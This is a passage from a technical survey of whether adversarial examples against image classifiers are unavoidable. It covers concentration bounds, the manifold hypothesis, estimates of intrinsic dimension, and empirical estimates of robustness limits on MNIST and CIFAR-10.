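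|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 99.3% |
| 10^256 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A very small restriction on the data can produce the last row. Suppose the values in a class are independent and evenly spread over all of the 256 grey levels except the brightest. Each value then covers 255/256 of the full range, so U = (256/255)^n, or about 10^256. In general, if U grows like e^(λn), the bound becomes 1 − e^(n(λ − πγ))/(2π√(nγ)). If λ > πγ, this is negative for large n, and the theorem gives no information.

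However, a class can be vulnerable even when the bound guarantees nothing. For the class without the brightest level, the formula guarantees nothing until the change reaches about 9 grey levels per value. We can produce this class by shrinking the whole cube by 1/256, which moves a typical point by less than 0.9. Almost every point in the full cube is within 1.23 of a point with another label, so almost every member of the class is within about 2.1 of one, which is only 1.4 grey levels per value.

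A high input dimension alone does not make a task harder either. Shafahi and colleagues prove that if every MNIST digit is enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, the mean squared change needed to defeat every classifier stays the same. This is because any classifier for one size can be converted into a classifier for the other by enlarging or shrinking the image first. As n grows, U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of dimension on the bound.

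The choice of norm also matters. A classifier may depend on a single value, for example whether the first pixel is darker or brighter than mid-grey. On evenly spread data, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 flips the label only if that pixel was already within 8/255 of the border, which is true for about 6% of inputs. Changing the other 150,527 values as well doesn't help the attacker. Shafahi and colleagues' bound is therefore nearly useless for small ℓ∞ changes on the cube, and they show that it cannot be improved much. The same kind of classifier is a counterexample to Dohmatob's ℓ∞ result, in which the necessary change is smaller than in ℓ2 by a factor of √n. If the data are normal noise and all errors occur where the first value exceeds some threshold, the distance to the nearest error is the same in both norms.

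Some theorems make an assumption about the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any constant depth and any width. The proof uses concentration on the group of rotations. It does not cover trained networks, because their weights are no longer random.

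### Data that allow a robust classifier

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. The inputs are scaled to lie inside a ball of radius 1, at least 0.1 from its surface, and can be changed by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, where ε ≤ 0.1. The answer uses localised distributions. A class is localised if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of its probability but has a volume of at most Ce^(−εn). The paper calls such distributions "concentrated", but this property is quite different from concentration of measure.

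The first theorem states that if a classifier withstands adversarial changes on all but a fraction δ of inputs, at least one class must be localised.

1. The overall failure rate under attack is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a failure rate of δ or less. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class.
2. Let A⁻ be the core of A, the points whose whole norm ball of radius ε lies inside A. Only these points are safe, so the core holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
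3. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of the core gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits how small such a sum of sets can be: Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + ε · Vol(B)^(1/n), where B is the ball of radius 1.
4. Since A lies inside B, we can replace Vol(B) by Vol(A) and rearrange. This gives Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)^n · Vol(A), which is at most e^(−εn) · Vol(A).

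Removing a thin layer from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume. For example, when n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the core has less than 10^-140 of the volume of A.

For the same reason, being localised is a weak condition. A ball of radius 0.9 also has less than 10^-140 of the volume of B, so the requirement to stay 0.1 from the surface already localises every class relative to B. The theorem is more informative when the classifier gives the class a small region A. Pal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every picture "dog" when 95% of the pictures show dogs. It is very robust, but A is the whole space.

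Localised classes can overlap completely, which makes even an accurate classifier impossible, so the second theorem requires separation. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a fraction γ of the class lies within 2ε of other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier that fails under attack on at most δ + γ of inputs. It assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, unless the point is also within ε of another class's set. The construction does not require the sets to have small volume. But in high dimensions, sets that each fill a substantial fraction of the cube cannot be far apart, so classes that meet the condition will usually be localised too.

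### A robust task on the sphere

Pal and colleagues illustrate this on the sphere, where the earlier theorems seemed to rule out robustness. They choose a point P and put the first class within an angle of 0.1 radians of it. The density of this class at angle θ from P is proportional to 1/(sin θ)^(n−2). The area at that angle is proportional to (sin θ)^(n−2), so the two factors cancel and every angle between 0 and 0.1 is equally likely. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere.

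A flat cut at 0.1 radians separates the classes without error. Moving points by up to 0.01 along the surface can push only 10% of the first class across the cut, in any dimension. Nearly all of the second class is also safe from small changes because it lies close to the equator halfway between P and the opposite point.

If the first class covered its cap evenly, then with n = 500, fewer than 1 in 10^22 of its points would lie more than 0.01 from the border. Both versions of the class occupy the same tiny part of the sphere, so small volume alone does not protect a class. The first version is protected by its extremely high density near P, which makes U infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous.

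The possibility and impossibility theorems therefore do not contradict each other, and the concentric spheres satisfy the assumptions of both. Each sphere has zero volume in the surrounding space and a gap separates the two classes, so Pal and colleagues' second theorem guarantees that a robust classifier exists, such as the cut at radius 1.15. But the points on each sphere are also concentrated, so the spheres bound still applies to any classifier that makes errors. Localisation and separation determine whether a robust classifier can exist, while concentration limits how far the average point can be from the nearest error at a given error rate.

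### Finding a robust classifier

Even when a robust classifier provably exists, learning it may need more data than ordinary learning, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) show in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They study two classes, each consisting of normal noise around a mean, where the two means are opposite vectors. They set the noise so that one labelled example is enough for high ordinary accuracy. Using that example as the weights of a linear classifier works because the faint signal adds up over all n values while the noise partly cancels.

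An ℓ∞ attacker can exploit the noise in these weights by pushing each input value in the direction that its weight makes most harmful. Averaging more examples reduces the noise. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) state that the number of examples required is at least of order √n. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, this is 55 for CIFAR-10 images and 388 for ImageNet images. The requirement again depends on the data, as Xiong and colleagues report that the corresponding task needs fewer examples with two-valued inputs than with normal noise.

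Computation can be an obstacle even when data are plentiful. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) prove that for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to find a robust classifier if one exists. This is compatible with the √n result, because √n grows slowly with dimension. But the search may take exponential time.

They then construct a task for which an algorithm can quickly learn an accurate, simple linear classifier, and a classifier robust to large changes exists. Yet no efficient "statistical query" algorithm can learn a classifier that withstands even small changes. Statistical query algorithms learn from approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples, and they include many standard training methods.

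*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces this restriction with a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, a classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but learning one is computationally hard. Both tasks were built to be hard, so they show that efficient robust learning can fail, not that it must fail for photographs. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) also attributes the gap to limits on running time. Without those limits, robust and ordinary learning need comparable amounts of data.

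### The size of the network

A further obstacle is the number of adjustable weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models that fit their training data so closely that they also fit some of the noise in the labels. The relevant measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. For N training examples, n input values and p parameters, it must be at least of order

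s · √(Nn/p),

where s is how far the training error lies below the noise level. Ordinary fitting needs roughly as many parameters as examples, but keeping the Lipschitz constant small needs about n times more. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Nn is about 150 million. The theorem gives only a necessary condition, so a network of that size may still be fragile. It also places no limit on a model that leaves the noise unfitted.

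*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends this law to classifiers, which also need on the order of Nn parameters to combine low training error with stable, confident predictions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on weight size for two-layer ReLU networks, with a bound that is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The limit is necessary for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed some with unbounded weights that violate the law.

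The law also assumes that the data are strongly concentrated. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) weakens this assumption to a slower, exponential form of concentration but adds a condition on the model's capacity. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the concentration assumption and finds that on the order of N parameters may then be enough. According to the review in *Does Order Matter* (2026), the paper's general lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows like N^(1/n). This factor is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so the bound imposes almost no constraint without an assumption about the data.

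Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable thus depends on how the data are distributed, and the proofs mostly use distributions chosen for their simplicity. Xiong and colleagues found in their survey that most formal results rest on uniform, normal or two-valued data and on assumptions that are unrealistic for real datasets. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because every task has some robustness limit, which depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker. They consider it impossible to know the exact distribution of photographs, and therefore the limit.

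## Why the distribution of natural images has not been written down

A formal description of a classification task specifies the set of inputs that can occur, the probability of each kind of input, and the correct label of every input. The labels must also cover images that no camera would record, because an attacker can produce them. Gilmer and colleagues could state all of this in a few lines for the concentric spheres, but nobody has done so for photographs.

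### Scenes and labels without formulas

The pixel values in a photograph depend on the objects in front of the camera, the light, the lens and the sensor. Physics describes how light from a given scene reaches the sensor, but no equation determines which scenes exist or how often a camera meets them. Theoretical guarantees therefore often rely on constants that nobody can check on realistic data, as *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) points out.

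The distribution of some synthetic test images can be written down. In one set, a program draws 64 by 64 pixel pictures of a square, an ellipse and a heart in many combinations of size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. With ten settings for each of these four factors, 10,000 pictures of each shape cover every combination. A street scene with 20 such factors would need 10^20 pictures, and someone would first have to list the factors.

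The correct label has no formula either, because it records what people see. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make the usual assumption that each image has exactly one true label, which might reflect a human's classification. But people sometimes disagree, as they did about the images that divided robust networks in the experiment described earlier. Those images were unusually hard, but an attack also tends to move images towards the borders between classes.

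The alternative is to give each image a probability for every label. This captures disagreement better but requires many judgements per image. If people split evenly between two labels, asking ten of them estimates each label's share with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Datasets also contain labelling mistakes, which Xiong and colleagues list among the properties of data that affect robustness.

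### The manifold hypothesis

Photographs might still have a simple structure that makes a description feasible. Suppose a fixed camera photographs a cup on a turntable. Each picture has 150,528 values, but as the cup turns, the pictures trace a one-dimensional closed curve. If the lamp's brightness also changes, they form a two-dimensional surface. Curves and surfaces like these are examples of manifolds. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images in general lie on or near a manifold whose intrinsic dimension is far below the input dimension.

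*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two common arguments for the manifold hypothesis. The first is that small changes of contrast or brightness turn an image into other plausible images, so natural images have other natural images near them. The second is that pixels chosen at random almost never form a meaningful picture, so natural images occupy very little of the space. Neither argument gives the dimension or establishes that the set is smooth, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes the hypothesis as still debated.

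### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

The usual estimate relies on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 2^d on a d-dimensional manifold. In high dimensions, then, most of the neighbours within a given radius lie close to its edge. The calculation has four steps:

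1. Choose an image and measure the ℓ2 distances T₁, …, T_k to its k nearest neighbours in the dataset, from nearest to furthest.
2. Compute ln(T_k/T_j) for each of the first k − 1 neighbours and average the results.
3. Take the reciprocal of this average, which is the estimate of the dimension around that image.
4. For the whole dataset, average the values from step 2 over all images and then take the reciprocal.

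For example, if k = 3 and the distances are 5, 8 and 10, the logarithms are 0.69 and 0.22, their average is 0.46, and the estimate is 2.2. If the distances are 9, 9.6 and 10, the average falls to 0.073 and the estimate rises to 13.7.

Pope and colleagues applied this method to common datasets:

| Dataset | Input dimension | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 | 13 |
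| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

Salvatore and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension using only each image's two nearest neighbours. They obtained about 20 for single CIFAR-10 classes and about 45 for larger photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, and they treat these figures as lower bounds.

The method underestimates high dimensions because it assumes that the neighbours are very close. Within a small enough region, a manifold is nearly flat and the data are evenly spread, so the number of neighbours within radius r grows like r^d. But with N images, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks only like N^(−1/d). Increasing N from 1,000 to a million makes this distance 1,000 times smaller if d = 1, half as large if d = 10, and only 7% smaller if d = 100. When d is large, the neighbours are therefore so far away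 that the data thin out or end within the radius. The count then grows more slowly than r^d, so the estimate is too low.

Pope and colleagues measured how far such estimates fall below the true dimension by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. With noise in 2,560 independent directions, the true dimension is at least 2,560, but the estimates ranged from 136 to 197. With 256 directions, they ranged from 20 to 28, which overlaps with the results for ordinary photographs. An estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10 therefore does not rule out a true dimension in the hundreds.

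The estimate is a lower bound only as a rule of thumb. Pope and colleagues also tested the method on dog pictures from an image generator with a known number of free inputs. The intrinsic dimension of the pictures cannot exceed that number. With 8 free inputs, the estimate reached 12.0 for k = 25, above the limit of 8. The estimates for 64 and 128 free inputs were about the same as each other, between 20 and 32 depending on k.

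The choice of estimation method matters just as much. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues obtained intrinsic dimensions of 7, 11 and 96 from three other estimators, although they consider those less reliable for images. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods on 698 pictures of a sculpted face, in which only the lighting and two camera angles vary. The estimates range from 3.5 to 25.7, but most lie between 3 and 6.

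Even comparisons between estimates of intrinsic dimension can mislead. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the intrinsic dimension of data cannot increase as they pass through the layers of an ordinary network, yet the estimates usually rise in the early layers. The estimates therefore do not preserve the order of the true dimensions there, and subtracting a constant error would not fix this.

### The number of samples

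Even if the intrinsic dimension is low, learning the manifold from examples may take far too many of them. Koulakis and Seibold quote a 2012 theorem by Genovese and colleagues for smooth manifolds and samples with a little noise. It concerns the largest distance between the true manifold and the one that a method has learned. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the best possible method reduces this distance in proportion to

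N^(−2/(2+d)).

The formula has d in the exponent, and the input dimension does not appear in it. Halving the error takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as many samples, which is 8 times as many for d = 4, about 2,000 times for d = 20 and about 6 million times for d = 43. ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.3 million photographs, so at d = 43, halving the error obtained with that set would take nearly 8 trillion photographs.

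Networks classify well with far fewer images than that, since ordinary accuracy does not require an accurate map of the whole manifold. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish generated pictures of two dog breeds. The networks needed more training examples to reach the same accuracy when the pictures had more free inputs. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across made little difference. A low intrinsic dimension may therefore explain why networks can learn from photographs, but a safety proof has to hold even where the learned map is least accurate.

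### Separate pieces and irregular points

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but a handwritten 1 can probably vary in fewer ways than an 8. One can also gradually turn any 2 into any other 2 without leaving the set of 2s, while turning a 2 into an 8 would probably produce shapes along the way that are neither.

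Brown and colleagues tested whether the data lie in separate pieces. A generator that turns noise into images continuously cannot produce a set with gaps, so if there are gaps between classes, training one generator per class should work better than training one for everything, even with the same total computation. On MNIST, separate generators improved a standard image-quality score from 19.1 to 13.5 (lower is better), whereas splitting the digits at random worsened it to 23.7. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. On SVHN the difference was within the noise, and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the separate generators did worse, which they attribute to the small number of images per class.

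Brown and colleagues also found that the estimated dimension varied between classes on every dataset except SVHN. Repeating the estimates on random subsets showed that chance could not explain the differences. The estimator's bias is harder to rule out, because it depends on the true dimension and the number of samples. The researchers add that some classes may touch, as 1s and 7s might, and that the dimension could vary within a single piece, which their hypothesis does not cover.

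Smoothness has been tested directly in language models, which divide text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each as a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) count the tokens within each distance of a given token. If the embeddings lie on a manifold, plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance should give a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. A significant change in slope is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

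The test rejected the hypothesis at 68 of GPT2's 50,257 tokens, and at between 33 and 54 tokens in each of three other models. That is only about one token in 1,000. Running so many tests would produce some false alarms by chance, but after allowing for the number of tests, Robinson and colleagues still report p-values of 3 × 10^-7 or lower for the clearest case in each model. Many of these tokens are word beginnings or fragments.

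The straight line holds only up to a distance called the reach, which is small where a manifold bends sharply or nearly touches itself. Robinson and colleagues set this limit by inspecting plots. If the true reach is smaller, the tokens could still lie on a manifold with very sharp bends. The result does not directly apply to photographs, but the geometry of the tokens was hard to settle even with the complete list available, and for photographs we have only a sample.

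*Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) describes how a program can sometimes certify that a particular smooth surface lies close to all possible inputs, given repeated measurements of each input and normally distributed noise. This does not prove that the inputs form a manifold, because a branched or fractal set can also lie close to a smooth surface.

The certificate also requires an assumption, from outside the data, that every small region around a possible input has at least a stated probability. Without it, some inputs could be so rare that the sample contains none of them, and these may be the important ones for a safety case. Choi's method could then only bound the probability that an input lies far from the surface.

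### When the world differs from the dataset

All these measurements describe a dataset, but a system in use receives different data. A different camera, a change of season, or new kinds of vehicle on the road will alter which images occur and how often. If someone attacks the system, the frequencies seen in normal use no longer apply.

Light alone can alter the apparent geometry of natural images. The *3L-D* dataset contains photographs taken at several light levels, from daylight to near darkness, and their estimated intrinsic dimension differs between levels. The *3L-D* paper (2026) attributes this difference to sensor noise, which adds random directions at the small distances that nearest-neighbour methods use. The clean images appear to share one low-dimensional structure, so a description of the daylight images would need a noise model to cover the dark ones.

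### How little volume image classes occupy

The theorems on localised distributions concern volume, which we can estimate without assuming a manifold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did this for three image collections: vegetable seeds, food and pictures from ten AI image generators. They enclosed each class in a box and compared its volume with that of the cube of all possible images, which is 1. To make the box fit tightly, they aligned its sides with the principal components of the class, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Each side's length is the difference between the largest and smallest values in that direction.

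They express the result as an exponent,

λ = −ln(volume)/n,

so that the volume is e^(−λn). For the seeds, the average exponent rises from 0.80 for images of 32 by 32 pixels to 1.82 at 64 by 64 and 2.91 at 96 by 96. The typical side of the box (the geometric mean) has length e^(−λ), which falls from 0.45 to 0.054. The volume itself falls from about 10^-1,067 to about 10^-34,900. The food and AI-generated pictures follow the same trend, reaching 2.27 and 2.70.

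Most of this small volume is common to all images in a collection. A box around the whole seed collection already has an exponent of 2.31 at 96 by 96 pixels. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution increases, so the images vary very little in most directions.

These exponents make the bounded-density theorem of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative about the images. A class that fits inside a box of volume e^(−λn) must have a peak density U of at least e^(λn), so the theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change γ reaches about λ/π. With λ = 0.80, that is about 0.25, equivalent to changing a typical value by half its full range. The attacks in the same paper usually need a γ between 10^-6 and 10^-4, or at most about 2.5 grey levels. The lack of a guarantee does not make the images robust, because robustness also depends on how far apart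 the classes are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this separation generally intractable to assess for real images.

The exponents are uncertain because the collections are small. Each class has 300 original photographs, which can vary in at most 299 directions, while images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 values. A box around the originals would therefore have no width in the remaining directions and no volume. To give it volume, the group made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They call this a numerical device and do not claim that it samples the true distribution. In most directions, the width of the box depends as much on these edits as on the original photographs.

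The number of images also affects the trend. At 32 by 32 pixels there are about ten images per dimension, but at 96 by 96 there are barely more than one. With so few images, some directions look narrower than they are. For independent normal noise, this effect would raise the exponent by nearly 0.4 between the two sizes. The measured rise is 2.11, but edited copies of 300 photographs are far from independent, so the effect could be larger here. The finding that images occupy a tiny volume is much more reliable than the exact exponents or their growth.

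### Learned generators as a substitute

One could use an image generator's distribution in place of the missing description, though its dimension may simply reflect a design choice. Generators now produce convincing photographs, we can sample from their distributions exactly, and for some types we can also compute a density. But a generator that turns 128 random numbers into an image produces pictures with an intrinsic dimension of at most 128, whatever the dimension of real photographs.

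Diffusion models do not have this restriction, because they start from noise with n values, as many as the image has, and learn to remove it in small steps. Adding noise of size σ to the images gives every possible image a positive density. Near a d-dimensional manifold, this density grows like σ^(d−n) as σ shrinks, so its growth rate gives an estimate of d. Both the density and the estimate of d describe the model's distribution, so they are accurate for photographs only to the extent that this distribution matches that of photographs.

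Training a generator on real images does not guarantee that it learns their true distribution. Many generators learn by maximising the density they assign to real images. Brown and colleagues explain that if the images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a model can raise this density without limit by concentrating its probability ever closer to the manifold. It can do so even if its probabilities along the manifold are wrong, so it may miss the true distribution even with unlimited data.

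Generators also make errors in the gaps between classes. If real images lie on separate pieces, a continuous generator must also produce some images in between. Their total probability may be tiny, but they fall where a robustness proof depends most on knowing which images can occur. A generator also does not establish the correct labels for its images, since a person may not see a horse in an image generated from the request "horse".

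A generator with good average quality can still be too inaccurate to support a safety claim. Even if we knew that no event's probability under the generator differs from its true probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, a classifier that provably makes no errors on generated images could still be wrong on one real image in 1,000. To support an error rate of one in a million, the generator would have to be 1,000 times more accurate, including on rare scenes that its training data may not contain. Koulakis and Seibold can measure the worst error of a learned manifold because they built the true one themselves, but we have no true manifold to compare with for photographs.

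## Estimating the limit of robustness from samples

Researchers can estimate a task's robustness limit from a sample of images, without a formula for their distribution. For classifiers with error rate α and changes of up to ε, this limit is 1 − h(α, ε). As before, h is the smallest probability that a set of probability α can have after expansion by ε. To estimate h, they search for a set that contains a fraction α of the images and has few others within ε of it.

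The search gives only a lower bound on the limit. If it finds a set of probability 5% that grows to 10%, the limit is at least 90%, so the distribution of the images does not rule out a robust classifier with 5% errors. If it finds only sets that grow to 80%, a better set may still exist, so the limit remains unknown.

### A half-space of handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. They cut across the first principal component, the direction along which the digits vary most, and placed the cut so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it. On the test images, the half-space again contained 1%, and the average ℓ2 distance to it was 6.59.

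An ordinary convolutional network they trained had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but the nearest errors found were only 1.3 away on average. An adversarially trained network published by Aleksander Madry and colleagues had an error rate of 1.4%, and its nearest errors were about 5.0 away on average. The true distances may be smaller, because an attack can miss the nearest error. Still, adversarial training seems to have pushed errors much further away without making them rarer, which would be impossible under the spheres bound.

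MNIST images have a typical length of about 9.4. If they were spread evenly over a sphere of that radius, an error rate of 1% would limit the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.8. This limit does not apply to the digits because most of their variation lies along about 100 of the 784 directions. The distance to a half-space also depends heavily on its direction. When Gilmer and colleagues chose a half-space that cut across a direction with little variation, it held 0.01% of the images but was 0.084 from a typical one.

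### Searching with boxes and balls

Mahloujifar and colleagues search only among simple sets, for which a sample gives reliable estimates of the probability of both the set and its expansion. A search over all sets would be useless because it could pick out 1% of the sample as isolated points, which are far from the other images but have almost no probability under the true distribution. When the researchers tried sets defined by neural networks, the results on training images did not carry over to new ones.

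For ℓ∞ changes, their error set is everything outside a number T of boxes:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in dense regions come first.
2. Take the densest fraction q of the images and divide them into T clusters.
3. Enclose each cluster in a box and treat everything outside the boxes as the error set.
4. Adjust q to find the set that grows least while still holding at least a fraction α of the training images.
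5. Count the test images that lie within ε of this set.

The boxes keep the errors away from dense clusters, which an expanding error set would otherwise quickly cover. For ℓ2 changes, the error set is instead a union of balls around training images, added one at a time.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the smallest expansion found in the sample converges to h as T grows, provided the sample contains at least T⁴ images. They used T = 40 for CIFAR-10, which would require 2.56 million images, but the dataset has only 60,000. They could reduce the requirement to T², but convergence would be slower. The proof also assumes that the search finds the best set of its kind, which clustering does not guarantee.

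On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the group found a set that held 5.94% of the test images and grew to 18.13% when expanded by that radius. For comparison with Madry's network, which had an error rate of 12.70%, they found a larger set that grew from 14.22% to 29.21%, whereas attacks on the network succeeded for 52.96% of images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the gap was much smaller, with the set growing to 8.28% and attacks succeeding for 10.70% of images, and they concluded that the network was close to the limit. The method does not support that conclusion, since a better search might find a set that grows less.

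### Searching with half-spaces

A better search soon did. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, returned to flat cuts. If w is a direction of length 1 and the half-space consists of the points with w·x + b ≤ 0, the ℓ∞ distance from any other point to it is

(w·x + b) / ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Expanding the half-space by ε therefore just moves the cut by ε‖w‖₁, and the images beyond it are easy to count.

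‖w‖₁ is 1 if w depends on a single pixel value, and about 55 if w weights all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally. In the second case, the attacker can move the image about 55 times as far towards the cut. A good direction has a small ‖w‖₁ and large variation between images. Prescott and colleagues search for one by starting from each principal component and raising its entries to increasing powers, which shifts its weight towards a single pixel value.

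The table shows the sizes of the best sets after expansion, measured on test images. Before expansion, the sizes were about 1% for MNIST and between 5% and 6% for CIFAR-10.

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Half-spaces (Prescott and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 9.92% | 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
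| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and an error rate of 5%, the robustness limit is between about 93.7% and 95%. It cannot exceed 95% because the errors count as failures. The lower bound does not depend on a convergence theorem, because Prescott and colleagues chose each half-space on one half of the data and measured it on the other 30,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points.

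They also tested both methods on normal noise with 784 values, for which theory gives h exactly. With α = 5% and ε = 1, the true value is 25.95%. The half-space search gave 26.37%, but the search with boxes gave 89.75%. With α = 50%, every set of boxes that the older method found grew to cover the entire sample. Anyone who trusted those failures would have thought robustness impossible at a radius where it was merely limited. (The test favours half-spaces, which are provably the best sets for this kind of noise.)

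Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on the image collections they tested. Their evidence supports this well, but it does not provide a robust classifier. The ideal classifier in their argument labels everything outside the half-space correctly and everything inside it wrongly, so building it requires already knowing the correct labels. They acknowledge that there may be no learning method that can find it.

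### Taking account of where networks err

None of these searches uses the labels, so shuffling the labels among the images would leave the estimates unchanged. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with an example in which two classes are normally distributed around opposite means and the correct border is halfway between them. They prove that the set that grows least is a half-space at the far end of one class, where inputs are easiest to classify. A trained classifier would be more likely to err near the border.

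For example, suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the means are 4 apart. A half-space at the far end with a probability of 5% grows to 19% when expanded by 1. If a classifier instead makes 5% errors because its border is slightly misplaced, the same expansion raises them to 28%.

Zhang and Evans therefore search only for sets of images that people find hard to label. They use CIFAR-10H, a collection of many human judgements for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

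1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if people split evenly between it and another label, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. For the best robust networks of the time, the average score of misclassified images was between 0.17 and 0.23.

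The search then requires an average score of at least 0.17 within the error set. The next table gives the estimated robustness limits for an error rate of about 5%, averaged over five runs on test images.

| Allowed change | Labels ignored | Average label uncertainty at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
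| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the standard radius of 8/255, the estimate falls by only 1.4 percentage points, barely more than the variation between runs. Zhang and Evans emphasise a larger fall, from about 90% to 82%, at an error rate of 8%. At the time, the best robust network had an 8% error rate and a robust accuracy of 66%. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard now has a 6.3% error rate and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, still below both estimates.

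The 82% figure also comes from a search that may have missed better sets, so it only shows that the limit under Zhang and Evans's condition is at least about 82%, although they describe it as the most robustness one can hope for at that error rate. The search was fairly weak. It used boxes and balls placed with only 5,000 images, and even without the label condition it gave 92.4% at 8/255, where half-spaces had given 93.7%. Part of the fall to 82% may therefore reflect the difficulty of searching under the label condition.

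The condition also does little to make the set resemble a network's errors. A set with ten easy images for every completely mislabelled one has an average score of 0.18, which satisfies the condition. The scores are rarely available, because few collections have many human labels per image. Zhang and Evans tried to identify the uncertain images automatically from a network's predictions, but the results agreed only weakly with human judgements.

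They also examined classifiers that can decline to answer. Removing the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty raised one network's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. Removing 2% of the images could have raised it to 60.7% at most. The figures imply that the network had failed on roughly five in six of the removed images, though most of its failures were on other images.

### Later estimates

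A more direct way to use labels is to look for images that an attacker could make indistinguishable. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) draw a norm ball around every training image. If the balls of two images with different labels overlap, an attacker can move both images to the same point, and no classifier can get both right. They assign each image i a probability qᵢ of being classified correctly under attack, and require these probabilities to add up to at most 1 for any set of differently labelled images whose balls share a point. Maximising the average of the qᵢ then gives the highest robust accuracy any classifier could have on the training set.

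A maximum below 100% would prove that perfect robustness is impossible on those images, which the searches for slowly growing sets cannot do. For CIFAR-10, the maximum was 100% at ℓ2 radii of 1 and 2, where the best networks with certificates reached about 40% and 20%. The 100% figure is optimistic because a classifier could reach it by memorising the training images. New images may fall into the gaps between classes, and enough of them might make some balls overlap. Dai and colleagues also count errors against the original label, so their figures are not comparable with the concentration estimates.

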